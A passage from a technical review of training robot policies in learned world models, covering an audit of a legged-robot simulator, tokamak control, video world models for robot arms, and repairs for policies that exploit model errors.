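Singh (2026) examined that assumption in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*. Singh, an independent researcher working mostly on a 2017 laptop, rebuilt RWM and confirmed that its outputs, losses and gradients exactly matched those of the released code. Singh used the only recording the ETH Zurich team had released, which contains 200 seconds of simulated walking in ten episodes, all with the same gait on flat ground.

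Singh ran the audit entirely in simulation, testing policies on a home-built model of ANYmal D written for the physics simulator MuJoCo. The best evidence that this model is reasonable is that ETH Zurich's released policy fell in only 1 of 80 episodes there. Singh is the sole author, and no other group has reproduced the audit.

Singh's results supported RWM's central claim. Singh trained some models on their own rollouts and others with teacher forcing, holding out each of the ten episodes once for testing. The models trained on their own rollouts were better at predicting 368 steps (7.4 seconds) ahead on all ten episodes, but those trained with teacher forcing were better at predicting one step ahead.

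| Steps ahead | Error of teacher forcing divided by error of rollout training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 |
| 24 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.0 |
| 368 | 5.0 |

An engineer who checked only the next step would therefore have chosen the wrong training method. After two seconds, the teacher-forced model's predicted joint angles were off by 7.0 degrees on average, compared with 3.4 degrees for the rollout-trained model. Over a walk of 1.5 metres, the teacher-forced model misplaced the robot by 0.84 metres and the rollout-trained model by 0.51 metres. Both position errors were larger than the 0.45 metres that resulted from assuming the robot kept its last measured velocity.

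A plausible explanation for the reversal is that small differences grow in some models and shrink in others. Singh started pairs of rollouts from almost identical internal states and measured how fast they separated. In models trained one step ahead, the gap grew at an average rate of 0.61 per second, which multiplies it by about 3.4 over two seconds. In models trained on eight of their own steps, it shrank at 0.43 per second, to about 42% of its original size over the same time. The checkpoint that ETH Zurich released, which learned from far more data than Singh had, does not fit this explanation, because its predictions are accurate even though small differences grow in it.

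One-step checks also hid the damage from shrinking a model, which engineers may want to do for a robot's onboard computer. With 30% of their weights removed, Singh's models kept 90% of their predictive skill one step ahead but only 39% at 100 steps. Brief retraining restored the lost skill.

#### A good ranking on the wrong scale

In the released checkpoint, disagreement was high where predictions were wrong. At 100 steps, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

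The disagreement was far too small to be a correct standard deviation. About 68% of outcomes should have fallen within that distance of the prediction, but only 4.6% did. Singh had to multiply the disagreement by 6.6 to reach 68% coverage one step ahead, by 31 at 100 steps and by 42 at 368 steps. These figures may understate the problem, because the checkpoint may have been trained on the same recording.

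The penalty is too small by a factor that changes along the rollout, so an engineer cannot correct it with a single fixed weight. A weight that suited the first step would be almost five times too small by step 100, where the policy is most likely to be training on predictions that do not match the real machine.

The ensemble's design causes part of the problem. The five output networks share one recurrent network, which holds most of the parameters, so they tend to make the same mistakes. The released code also feeds their average prediction back to all five at every step, which keeps their predictions from diverging. When Singh fed each one its own predictions instead, coverage at 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%.

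The audit also found no usable way to detect poor predictions within a rollout. A score based on whether predicted joint angles agreed with predicted joint speeds did no better than chance at detecting when the model had become less accurate than a forecast of no change, since a prediction can be physically consistent and still wrong.

#### A recording without falls

None of the 10,000 rows in the released recording shows a fall. Singh used only this recording to train three rebuilt models, each with a single output network, and then trained policies inside them. These policies fell in at most 0.2% of imagined episodes but in all 80 episodes in the physics model. Their imagined scores of 3.79 to 5.13 were still higher than the 2.07 of a policy trained in the released model, which fell in 10% of episodes.

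Singh also gave the rebuilt models the true sequence of states leading up to a real fall. They predicted the fall within 0.2 seconds in 0 to 12% of cases. The part of the network that predicts the end of an episode had not learned to predict falls, because none of its training examples ended in one. The released model had more training data but still missed all eight falls of its own policy.

This is strong evidence that a world model learns nothing about failure from a recording without failures, but weaker evidence that the missing falls caused the policies to fail. Other factors may also have contributed. The rebuilt models had trained on about 8,000 steps, 0.13% of what RWM used, and had no penalty for uncertainty. Only about 13% of the velocity commands used in policy training were close to any in the recording. A cleaner experiment would add falls to the same recording and change nothing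 else.

Adding the penalty did not solve the problem. With five output networks trained on the same recording, one policy stood still and another fell in every physics episode. As the ETH Zurich team argued, a policy that stays close to the data may not need a model that can predict falls, but this penalty did not produce a policy that both stayed close to the data and walked.

Singh then generated 6 million steps in the physics model, including random movements and data from earlier policies, many of which had fallen. The world model trained on these steps predicted too many falls instead of too few. ETH Zurich's policy fell in 15.5% of its imagined episodes, although it hardly ever fell in the physics model. A new policy trained in this world model learned to end each imagined episode immediately, because the penalty for disagreement outweighed any reward for walking. Singh attributes part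 of this failure to faults in the audit's own training procedure, including too few passes over the data. Failure data are probably necessary, but training on them can also make a model predict falls that would not happen.

#### Better predictions, worse walking

In a last set of tests, Singh fine-tuned copies of the released model on data from the physics model in which the policies would have to walk. The result was an extreme case of objective mismatch, in which all 18 copies predicted more accurately one and eight steps ahead, but 13 no longer produced walking policies. At the original learning rate, 20 small updates were enough to cause this.

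The most promising check was to run ETH Zurich's trusted policy inside each model and see how well it walked there. This ranked the models in roughly the right order, whereas ranking them by short-range error partly reversed it. Because all the models descended from one checkpoint, the check may measure only how far each had moved from it. The check also requires a policy that already works, which a team building its first world model won't have.

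The policies in these tests were immature. Even the best ones from the audit's earlier comparison of compressed models fell in 31% to 45% of episodes, after a training run that Singh kept short to suit the laptop. The main tests, which Singh chose in advance, did not settle which measure of a world model best predicts walking. A team with more computing power and a physical ANYmal D could well get different numbers. Still, the audit shows that a world model can pass the usual accuracy checks and be useless for training.

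### Controlling a fusion plasma

An agent trained in imagination has also controlled a tokamak, an industrial-scale machine that holds a very hot gas of charged particles, called a plasma, in a ring-shaped magnetic field. Sometimes the field lines break and reconnect. This is called a tearing instability, and it can end the experiment abruptly. Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, trained a controller to prevent it at DIII-D, the largest magnetic fusion facility in the United States.

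The group had built a neural network that estimates the likelihood of a future tearing instability from measurements and control settings, and used it as the controller's training environment. On the physical tokamak, the controller kept the estimated likelihood below a chosen threshold while maintaining high plasma performance.

The main difference from the ANYmal D recording is that this world model predicted the failure itself. Tokamak operators have lost many plasmas to tearing, so a network can learn the warning signs from past examples. A robot company that records only successful work has no such examples. The result at DIII-D is still a demonstration and not a long operating record. The network also estimated the likelihood of tearing that the controller kept low, so a count of actual instabilities over many experiments would be stronger evidence.

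## Experiments on robot arms trained in video world models

Unlike a walking robot, an arm that puts things away has to find them in a camera image, so its world model has to generate video. Instead of training the arm in such a model, a roboticist could record more demonstrations, let the arm learn by trial and error on the real task, or build a physics simulator. In published studies that compared these approaches, the arm that practised in a video world model has usually done best so far, sometimes by a wide margin, but the tests cover only a few tasks and each result is based on 10 to 50 trials.

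### Practice from a single image

*World-Gymnast* (Sharma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared training in a video world model with training on demonstrations and training in a physics simulator. All the policies started from the same VLA, OpenVLA-OFT, which had learned to imitate demonstrations recorded with a WidowX robot arm. The world model had about 600 million parameters and had learned from Open X-Embodiment, a large shared collection of robot recordings.

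A practice task consists of one image of a scene and an instruction, such as "put carrot on plate". The policy outputs five actions at a time, the world model generates the images that should follow, and the rollout continues for up to 40 steps. The reward model is GPT-4o, a vision-language model from OpenAI. It receives the instruction and every third image, and returns 1 if the arm completed the task and 0 if it did not. Its prompt includes a warning that the video may contain artefacts, so GPT-4o also has to distinguish flaws in the video from failures of the policy.

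The policy attempts each task eight times from the same image. It chooses its actions partly at random, so the attempts differ, and the update depends on how each one did relative to the group. If rₖ is the verdict on attempt k, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight verdicts, the advantage of the attempt is

Aₖ = (rₖ − μ) / (σ + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With two successes in eight, each success has an advantage of +1.62 and each failure −0.54. The algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), makes every action in a successful attempt more likely and every action in a failed one less likely, within a limit on how much one update can change the probabilities. It does not work out which action decided the outcome. If all eight attempts end the same way, the algorithm discards the group, so the method needs a policy that already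 succeeds now and then.

World-Gymnast drops the penalty that kept Dreamer 4 close to the behaviour it had copied, and has no uncertainty penalty like MOPO's. The reward therefore does not discourage the policy from entering situations that the world model predicts badly.

For the real tests, Sharma and colleagues used AutoEval, a public facility in which WidowX arms attempt tasks and a separate policy resets the scene afterwards. Each policy made 10 attempts at a task, and the researchers repeated this five times. The table gives success rates in per cent, with standard errors.

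| Task | Demonstrations only | Imitation of imagined successes | SIMPLER physics simulator | World-Gymnast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 40 ± 10 | 30 ± 10 | 34 ± 7 | 58 ± 4 |
| Close the drawer | 62 ± 6 | 60 ± 8 | 74 ± 5 | 62 ± 6 |
| Put the eggplant into the blue sink | 4 ± 4 | 10 ± 3 | 32 ± 10 | 72 ± 10 |
| Put the eggplant into the yellow basket | 8 ± 4 | 17 ± 17 | 40 ± 10 | 78 ± 2 |

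The paper's abstract claims an improvement over supervised training of "as much as 18x". This figure comes from the blue sink, where success rose from 4% to 72%, or from 2 to 36 successes in 50 trials. The gain is large, but the original policy succeeded so rarely that one more success would have reduced the ratio to 12x. Averaged over the four tasks, success rose from 28.5% to 67.5%, a factor of 2.4.

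Most of that gain came from the eggplant task. Drawer opening improved by 18 points, which is less than twice the standard error of the difference, and drawer closing did not improve.

Imagined data alone did not produce the gain. To train the policy that imitated imagined successes, the researchers ran the original policy in the same world model for the same number of steps. They used a vision-language model to pick out the successful rollouts, then trained the policy to copy these along with the real demonstrations. It reached only 10% and 17% on the eggplant tasks. (This policy probably had fewer than 50 trials, since 50 trials can only give even percentages.) Sharma and colleagues suggest that copying is more vulnerable to hallucinations and to errors by the reward model. GRPO also learns from failed attempts, which copying discards.

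#### The comparison with a physics simulator

SIMPLER is a physics simulator that includes digital replicas of the WidowX set-up. Training in it gave better results than World-Gymnast at closing the drawer (74% against 62%) but worse on the other three tasks.

SIMPLER had an advantage over World-Gymnast because its policy practised on replicas of the four test scenes, while World-Gymnast's training set left those tasks out. But the original policy rarely completed any task in SIMPLER except closing the drawer. This put SIMPLER at a disadvantage, because success-or-failure rewards gave GRPO too little to compare on the other tasks.

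Sharma and colleagues therefore gave partial credit to the policy trained in the simulator. It received 0.1 for each of five conditions, such as grasping or lifting the object, and 1 for success, summed over the steps of an attempt. If an arm can receive this credit at every step, holding the eggplant in the air might score higher than putting it down. The simulator gave the better result on only one task, the one that the policy could already complete there.

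The experiment is good evidence that this world model was more useful than SIMPLER with this reward. It doesn't establish that world models are more useful than physics simulators in general, since simulators still had an advantage in Li and colleagues' work on walking robots.

World-Gymnast eventually outperformed SIMPLER at closing the drawer by specialising. Further imagined practice from one image of the actual test scene raised its success rate from 62% to 100%, but generally made the policy worse at other tasks. A restaurant that needed an arm for only one job could in principle train it this way from a picture of its own counter. In another experiment, the team fine-tuned the world model on about 100 real attempts at each of the four tasks, and a policy trained in the updated model closed the drawer in 95% of trials.

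The researchers also report gains from practice with distracting objects, new instructions and extra tasks. The success rate rose from 74% to between 78% and 81%, but they measured it inside the world model rather than on the arm, using a vision-language model to judge success.

### A few seconds of imagination at a time

World-Gymnast's reward arrives only when a rollout ends, so the world model has to predict the whole task. Packing a bag takes too long for that, because generated video becomes unreliable first. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RISE*, avoid the problem by scoring short stretches of a task. Their robot has two arms and three cameras, and they tested it on three jobs:

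- sorting coloured bricks from a moving conveyor belt into matching bins
- putting clothes into a backpack, lifting it and zipping it shut
- putting a cup into a cardboard-style box, folding the flaps and tucking in the tab.

RISE divides the world model into two networks. The dynamics model generates the camera images that should follow a chunk of 50 actions, which lasts about 1.7 seconds. The value model estimates from the images how far the task has progressed. Together they give the advantage of a chunk,

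A = [V(ô₁) + V(ô₂) + … + V(ô_H)] / H − V(o),

where o is the current observation, ô₁ to ô_H are the predicted ones, H is the length of the chunk and V is the value model's estimate. Suppose V is 0.40 for the glass robot's current image. If the images predicted for one movement average 0.46, the movement has an advantage of +0.06. If the gripper is about to miss the glass and the average falls to 0.31, the advantage is −0.09.

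The value model learns to predict what fraction of a demonstration has elapsed. This gives a steady measure of progress, but it hardly changes when the arm misses a grasp, so the model also learns from complete episodes that end in +1 for success or −1 for failure. When Yang and colleagues left out this second kind of training, success at sorting bricks fell from 70% to 35%. Recordings of failure were thus as important to the reward here as to the world models of walking robots.

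#### From recordings to imagined practice

The policy trains on real recordings before it practices in imagination. According to the appendix to *RISE*, each task had 2,286 to 3,063 human demonstrations and 507 to 610 attempts by the robot, some successful and some not. The box task also had 540 human corrections, in which a person took over when the robot was about to fail.

During the warm-up, every chunk of actions has a label for its advantage. Demonstrations and corrections automatically get the best label, while the value model labels the robot's own attempts on a ten-level scale. The policy learns which actions go with which label, so engineers can set the label to the highest level when the robot runs to get the actions it associates with good outcomes. The robot sorted bricks noticeably worse with the lowest level, which indicates that it had learned a real distinction from the labels.

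Imagined practice starts from a recorded real state. The policy proposes a chunk of actions, the dynamics model predicts the resulting images, and the value model scores them. The policy may then propose a second chunk from the imagined result. Like MBPO, RISE limits compounding error by keeping its rollouts short, to at most two chunks, or about 3.3 seconds. Finally, the policy learns to associate the proposed actions with their advantage.

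Yang and colleagues compared RISE with five other ways of training the same VLA, π0.5. Each rate below is a percentage based on 20 trials.

| Training | Brick sorting | Backpack packing | Box closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of demonstrations | 35 | 30 | 35 |
| Imitation with human corrections (DAgger) | 15 | 50 | 40 |
| Reinforcement learning on the robot (PPO) | 10 | 35 | 10 |
| Reinforcement learning on the robot (DSRL) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
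| Reinforcement learning from recordings (RECAP) | 50 | 40 | 60 |
| RISE | 85 | 85 | 95 |

RECAP is the most informative comparison for RISE because both learn from the same recordings and RISE's warm-up follows RECAP's method with small changes. The difference in their results therefore comes mainly from imagined practice. RISE succeeded in 17, 17 and 19 trials on the three tasks, against 10, 8 and 12 for RECAP, which are leads of 35, 45 and 35 percentage points. Training RECAP for another 50,000 steps did not close the gap on the bricks, where its success rate stayed between 30% and 50%. On the backpack, imitation with human corrections did better than RECAP, so RISE's lead over the best alternative was 35 points on every task.

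The weak results for learning on the physical robot are less conclusive, because DSRL had only 80 real episodes to learn from, whereas the arms in DayDreamer needed 8 to 10 hours of practice. Learning on the physical robot may work much better with more episodes.

RISE's result on brick sorting also warrants caution. The complete system scored 85% in the main comparison but 70% in the tests that remove one component at a time. Chance could easily explain the difference between 17 and 14 successes in sets of 20 trials, but at 70%, RISE's lead over RECAP would be 20 points instead of 35.

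#### How much of the work imagination does

The component tests all used brick sorting. Without imagined practice, the policy succeeded in 35% of trials. Scoring the policy's own proposed actions, but only from recorded states, raised this to 40%. Letting the policy also continue from imagined states raised it to 70%. Most of the benefit therefore came from situations that the recordings did not contain. The world model was evidently accurate enough in these situations over a second or two, even though they are where theory gives most reason to distrust such a model.

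The policy still needed real data. Yang and colleagues trained it on recordings and imagined practice mixed in different proportions. Its success rate was 5% when recordings made up a tenth of the mixture, 50% when they made up six tenths and 30% when they made up nine tenths. The researchers attribute the 5% result to the policy forgetting what it had learned from real experience.

The method also needs a fast dynamics model and a lot of computing. RISE's model generates 25 sets of images in under two seconds, while Cosmos, a larger video model from Nvidia, takes more than ten minutes. Training RISE's model took about seven days on 16 high-end graphics processors, followed by three days on eight processors for each task. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their model can still predict physically implausible events in rare situations, and leave handling uncertainty to future work.

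### Two smaller experiments

*WMPO* (2025) tests reinforcement learning in a video world model on the task of placing a square piece with a hole over a tightly fitting stick. The researchers trained a VLA on 200 demonstrations, then recorded 128 attempts by the resulting policy. They fine-tuned the world model on these attempts and continued training the policy inside it.

In 30 trials on the real robot, the original policy succeeded 53% of the time and the one trained in imagination succeeded 70% of the time. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy to prefer better examples over worse ones, reached 60%. World-Gymnast and RISE also reported gains, but the gain here amounts to five more successes than the original policy and three more than DPO.

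In *DreamPlan*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026) worked with a rope, a cloth and a soft toy, all of which are hard to simulate by hand. The policy is a vision-language model that uses the current scene and a picture of the goal to choose where one of two Franka arms should grasp the object and where to put it down. Conventional control software carries out the movement.

The untrained planner collected the world model's training data in about four hours of mostly unsuccessful attempts. The world model learned to predict only the object, against a white background, so that it did not use capacity on the arms and the lighting. For each starting image, the planner then proposed several actions, the world model generated the outcome of each, and GPT-4o picked the outcome closest to the goal. Training made the planner more likely to propose the action that led to that outcome than the others.

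Jia and colleagues call this reinforcement fine-tuning, but it is a limited form of practice, because the planner never acts from an imagined state and all the comparisons are made before training on them begins. In ten real trials per task, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1, the average score rose from 0.20 to 0.60 for the rope, from 0.10 to 0.35 for the cloth and from 0.70 to 0.85 for the toy.

*DreamPlan* also directly compares training in imagination with planning while the robot runs. When the untrained planner used the world model to check eight candidate actions before each movement, it scored 0.50 on average and took about 43 minutes per decision. The trained planner scored 0.60 and took about one second. A faster video model would narrow the time gap, but planning at this speed was too slow for practical work.

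### Generated demonstrations without reinforcement learning

Some systems, like DreamGen, use a world model only to produce demonstrations for imitation. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (Wang, Syed and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that lets a person steer a robot in generated video with a keyboard or a hand-held device. The person uses the robot to grasp a mug, for example, and the recording becomes a demonstration. The model runs at 15 frames a second on one consumer graphics card and stays stable for more than ten minutes.

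The researchers trained policies on 100 demonstrations per task, either all real, all generated or a mixture, and tested them on pushing a T-shaped block, sweeping up a pile, grasping a mug and routing a rope through clips. Each result for a task comes from ten trials on the real robot. The average scores were:

| Policy | Generated demonstrations only | Real demonstrations only |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 87.9% | 90.3% |
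| Action Chunking Transformer | 76.2% | 73.6% |
| π0.5 | 73.1% | 88.8% |

Generated demonstrations were about as good as real ones for the first two policies. For π0.5, the large VLA that RISE also used, replacing the real demonstrations with generated ones lowered its score by almost 16 points.

Generating the demonstrations also required real data. The world model for each task learned from about 600 real episodes of undirected play, which took one person around six hours to record. For a single set of 100 demonstrations, recording them on the real robot would be simpler. Building the world model is worthwhile if people use it to generate many more demonstrations, or if they have no access to the robot.

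This success seems to conflict with World-Gymnast, where imitating imagined rollouts achieved little. The results probably differ because a competent person controlled the imagined arm in the demonstrations here, while World-Gymnast had to filter the attempts of a policy that seldom succeeded on the hardest tasks. Imitation can pass on a skill through a world model, but reinforcement learning is better suited to producing a skill that neither the demonstrator nor the policy had.

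In *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors*, Wang, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) trained a world-action model, one network that predicts future images and robot actions together. They started with a model trained on video and taught it to imitate about 800 demonstrations per task. A planning program produced the demonstrations in a physics simulator, with random changes to textures, lighting and camera positions. The training used no reinforcement learning and the policy did not practise on its own predictions, so this was not imagination training, though it is easy to mistake for it.

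The team ran the policy, trained without real demonstrations, on a real Franka arm. It lifted a banana and a brick in 5 of 10 trials each, and opened a drawer and put a strawberry into a bowl in 2 of 10 each. Its average success rate was 35%, compared with 25% for a Diffusion Policy trained on 50 real demonstrations per task. The researchers warn against reading this as proof that world-action models are better, because the two policies differ in both design and data. The difference, 14 successes against 10 in 40 trials each, could also be due to chance. The result does show that some skill can transfer from a physics simulator to a real arm through such a model, but the policy failed in 65% of trials and is far from ready for work.

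In an earlier method, described in *A Recipe for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Manipulation*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a policy and a compact world model together on a million interactions in a physics simulator, then adjusted the policy with a small set of real demonstrations. They report that success on real arms was more than double that of methods that only imitate recordings (a relative increase of at least 113.3%). The world model works from the positions of objects and doesn't generate video. A separate vision system estimates those positions using a three-dimensional model of each object, so a kitchen that buys a new make of glass would have to supply a three-dimensional model of it.

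### Short tasks and undamaged goods

All these experiments tested brief, separate attempts. *DreamPlan* evaluated a single movement, and most tasks in the Interactive World Simulator tests ended after about 20 seconds. RISE's tasks had several stages, but each trial still ended with one bag, one box or a cleared workspace. None of the robots worked a shift in which they had to start the next attempt from the mess left by a failed one.

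The range of objects is also narrow. World-Gymnast's real tests involved a drawer and an eggplant, and RISE trained a separate policy on thousands of recordings for each of its three jobs. With so few trials, even a flawless result would be weak evidence of reliability, since a robot that fails one time in ten has a 12% chance of succeeding in 20 trials in a row.

For the glass robot, the most serious omission is that these studies award points for progress or completion and subtract none for damage. The rubric in *RISE* awards 2.5 points for each of four stages in the box task. It lists bent tabs as a typical failure, but a bent tab that still goes into its slot earns full marks. In the mug task of the Interactive World Simulator, the robot earns one point for grasping the mug and one for placing it on a plate, however hard it puts the mug down.

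A ranking by success rate can therefore differ from the one a restaurant would choose. Suppose one policy places 90 of 100 glasses, breaks 5 and harmlessly fails to pick up the other 5. A second places 80, breaks 1 and harmlessly fails to pick up 19. The first has the higher success rate, but under the earlier scoring of +1 for a placed glass and −20 for a broken one, it scores −10 and the second scores 60.

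The training rewards have the same gap. In World-Gymnast, GPT-4o returns 0 for any incomplete task, and RISE trains its value model with −1 for any failed episode. Under both schemes, smashing a glass is scored the same as failing to pick it up, so training does not favor the harmless failure.

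## Experiments where policies exploited model errors, and the repairs tried

Even when the reward is sound, a faulty world model can predict success for movements that would fail on the real robot. Several groups have seen policies learn to seek out these false successes, which is called model exploitation. They have tried to repair either the model or the way the policy trains in it.

### A box that moved by itself

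Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to lift a box off a table by its flexible handle. The policy learned from scratch inside a video world model, without first imitating anyone and without a penalty for unfamiliar behaviour. The world model had 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on 16.5 hours of recordings of the robot handling things without a fixed task.

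In imagination, the policy found two ways to raise the box without grasping it. In one, it moved the hand into a lifting pose and the box jumped into the hand. In the other, the hand stayed at a distance and the box slid towards it. A plausible cause is that a hand in a lifting pose usually holds a box in the recordings, so the model learned to generate one there. The reward model probably added to the problem, because it scores frames on whether they resemble labelled demonstrations of the task, and a frame of a box in a raised hand resembles them regardless of how the box got there.

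To repair the model, the researchers ran the exploiting policy on the physical robot and recorded what happened. They then went back to the world model trained on the original 16.5 hours of play data and fine-tuned it for 3,000 updates on that data and all the new recordings so far, with a fresh reward model. They did this seven times, adding 4.4 hours of recordings in total, about a fifth of the final training data. The first round added about 11 minutes and the fifth, the largest, added an hour. MBPO automates much the same cycle.

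The team also looked for errors by hand. A person wearing a headset steered the robot inside the world model until something looked wrong, and the team then collected real data on that kind of situation. This search finds errors without running a bad policy on the physical robot, but it finds only those a person thinks to look for.

Sample rollouts from the repaired model no longer show the two tricks. On the physical robot, the final policy lifted the box in 8 of 10 trials, compared with 7 for a policy that imitated demonstrations. All the reinforcement learning policies in this comparison trained with the repaired model's data, so the results don't show how much the seven rounds added.

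Repairing the model was also not enough by itself. A policy trained with PPO in the same model, with the same rewards, succeeded once in 10 trials. The better policy used a second, smaller world model to calculate how a slight change in each action would alter the reward, while the large model generated the images. When the small model also generated the images, the policy never succeeded. Amigo and colleagues describe the small model as "confidently wrong", because the spread of its predictions was about 28% of its actual error, compared with 67% for the large one. The spread therefore understated the error even in the large model, as Singh also found with ANYmal D.

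In another of their tasks, a quadruped had to push a cube into a football goal. It earned 1 for each frame that looked like the task and 10 for each frame with the cube in the goal. With short practice episodes, PPO learned to collect the small rewards by repeatedly approaching the cube and backing away. Retraining the world model on real movements would not have fixed this, because the fault was in the reward and would have remained even if the model had predicted every frame correctly. The researchers doubled the length of PPO's episodes, and the resulting policy reached the goal in 4 of 10 real trials. Their own method, which kept the short episodes, reached it in 9 of 10.

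### The cost of a failed attempt

Amigo and colleagues conclude that their method allows training "without risking hardware damage or unsafe behaviors". That is true of the imagined practice, but the repair requires the team to run policies on the robot because those policies are known to be wrong.

Exploiting the model's errors did little harm on the G1. When the hand missed an object, it closed on air and broke nothing. The policy could turn each joint by at most 0.02 radians per step, or about 11 degrees a second, and a separate controller kept the robot upright.

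Suppose instead that the glass robot's world model predicts that a glass will settle into its compartment whenever the gripper opens somewhere above the rack. The policy learns to let go early because that saves time. To correct the model in the same way, the restaurant would have to let the robot drop real glasses. The G1's practice episodes lasted 6.4 seconds, so 4.4 hours would hold almost 2,500 attempts of that length. If half of them broke a glass, the robot would break about 1,250 glasses, and somebody would have to clear the rack each time. The model might learn what happens to a glass released too early from far fewer attempts, but nobody knows in advance how many other errors the policy will exploit once this one is fixed.

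Correcting a model by running the exploiting policy on the real machine is easiest where failures do little harm. Using plastic glasses would reduce the cost of breakages, but plastic bounces where glass shatters, so the model would learn the wrong outcome. Failures can damage a large walking robot, so Li and colleagues did not let ANYmal D collect its own. And if a model wrongly predicts that an arm will pass harmlessly through a worker's hand, no one can run the exploiting policy with a real hand in the way.

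### Starting close to the failure

Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) start from a similar observation in *WoVR*. In their example, the world model shows an arm grasping an object that the real arm fails to grasp. They attribute such hallucinations to compounding error and to changes in the policy, whose actions gradually stop resembling those in the model's data. WoVR has three countermeasures.

The first repair stops the scene in the generated video from drifting. At every step, the model receives the real first frame of the episode along with its most recent frames. During training, the researchers add slight noise to the recent frames so that the model learns not to rely too heavily on their exact details. Without the fixed first frame, a standard measure of image error doubled over 512 frames, from 36.7 to 73.9.

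The second repair starts some of WoVR's rollouts just before the point where the original policy typically fails, instead of at the beginning of the task. In those rollouts, the world model has to predict only the decisive moments, starting from real images. For the glass robot, practice would start with the rim a few centimetres above the wire instead of with the tray on the counter. The researchers set this point once for each task instead of picking a frame from every recording.

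The third approach is co-training, which alternates between improving the world model and improving the policy. The world model is first trained on attempts by the original policy. The policy then practises in the world model and makes a limited number of real attempts, which are used to update the world model before practice resumes. Sharma and colleagues similarly updated World-Gymnast with real attempts.

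Jiang and colleagues tested the second and third measures separately in LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated arm tasks, with a physics simulator in place of the real world. The starting policy was trained to imitate only one demonstration per task. The figures are success rates in per cent on two groups of tasks.

| Version | Spatial | Object | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No imagined practice | 63.6 | 36.4 | 50.0 |
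| World model trained on 1,500 attempts by the original policy | 75.4 | 76.2 | 75.8 |
| World model trained on 2,500 attempts by the original policy | 77.8 | 77.2 | 77.5 |
| Co-training, but every rollout starts at the beginning | 81.6 | 77.8 | 79.7 |
| Complete WoVR | 84.2 | 80.8 | 82.5 |

A further 1,000 attempts by the original policy added 1.7 points. When the improved policy made those 1,000 attempts instead, the gain was 6.7 points. Training the model on the improved policy's mistakes therefore helped more than giving it more of the original policy's, which supports the approach taken with the G1. Starting near the failure added 2.8 points. Both effects are small compared with the 25.8 points already gained from practice in the uncorrected world model.

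The training curves show the problem that co-training is meant to solve. Before the update, the success rate in imagination could keep rising while the benchmark success rate lagged behind, so a team tracking only the imagined rate would have missed the gap. The two rates came closer together after the update.

Jiang and colleagues compared WoVR on hardware with the original policy and with WMPO, the earlier method that trains policies in a video world model without these measures. Each total covers three tasks, with 30 trials per task.

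| Arm | Original policy | WMPO | WoVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franka Emika Panda | 46 of 90 | 58 of 90 | 72 of 90 |
| AgileX Piper | 14 of 90 | 17 of 90 | 26 of 90 |

The Franka result is fairly strong. For instance, the original policy often opened the gripper too early and dropped a piece of bread, and training largely removed that fault. On the less precise Piper, the difference between WMPO and WoVR could be due to chance, and even the repaired policy failed in 71% of trials. A stronger starting policy, π0.5, improved from 31 to 51 successes in 90 trials on the same arm. WMPO also uses a different video model, so the comparisons with it don't show which of WoVR's measures helped on a real robot.

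### Discounting suspicious predictions

Another approach leaves the world model as it is and trusts it less where it seems to be wrong. In *HaWMPO*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) add a network that gives each stretch of eight imagined frames a hallucination score H between 0 and 1. To train it, they had the world model predict the outcomes of recorded actions, from both successful and failed attempts, and compared the predictions with the recordings. They compared the objects' appearance, depth and motion, as well as general image quality. Once trained, the network needs only the imagined frames, the actions, the current image and the first image of the episode.

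The score then reduces the reward R for that stretch:

R̂ = (1 − αH)R.

In the main experiments, α was 0.3, so a hallucinated success with the worst possible score still earns 0.7, compared with 0 for a failure. MOPO instead subtracts its penalty from the reward, which can push the reward below zero.

The effect is weaker still because HaWMPO uses GRPO, which compares attempts within a group. Take eight attempts with two successes, one genuine and one fully hallucinated. Without the discount, both have an advantage of +1.62. The discount raises the genuine success to +1.96 and lowers the hallucinated one to +1.21, so training still reinforces the hallucination, only less. If the hallucinated attempt is the group's only success, its advantage is +2.47 with or without the discount, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels any uniform reduction in the rewards. The G1 policy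 could therefore have kept learning to make the box jump for as long as it had no real way of lifting it. The method helps most when the policy already succeeds fairly often.

The network's scores appear to be good. People labelled 50 imagined stretches from LIBERO and judged 18 of them to be hallucinated. Given one hallucinated and one sound stretch, the network ranked the hallucinated one as more suspicious about 94% of the time. Ranking by image quality alone was right 31% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Hallucinated frames can evidently look as sharp as correct ones, so checking for blur would not reliably find them.

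The effect on policies was mixed. After 200 training steps in LIBERO, the success rates in per cent were:

| Group of tasks | Without the discount | With the discount |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 69.2 | 77.2 |
| Object | 49.6 | 52.2 |
| Goal | 64.0 | 61.6 |

The average rose by 2.8 points, and nearly all of the gain came from one group. On the Goal tasks, a full discount (α = 1) gave 66.2%, which suggests the right strength depends on the task. ETH Zurich's team had the same difficulty with its penalty on ANYmal D. *HaWMPO* is inconsistent about whether the researchers tuned α for each group, though the main results match a fixed value of 0.3.

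Chen and colleagues also tested the policies on a G1 robot, which had to put a tissue into a box and headphones on a stand. The original policy succeeded in 27 of 40 trials, a version of WoVR in 29 and HaWMPO in 32. HaWMPO is built on WoVR without its co-training, so comparing the last two results comes close to testing the discount alone. Three extra successes in 40 could easily be due to chance, and the researchers call the evidence preliminary.

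### Exploits that did little harm

*PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026) reports several comparison runs in which the policy partly collapsed into actions that earned high rewards in the world model but made no sense in reality. On the physical arm, these policies "often still transferred well". This finding conflicts with the assumption behind all the repairs above, that exploitation in imagination leads to failure in reality.

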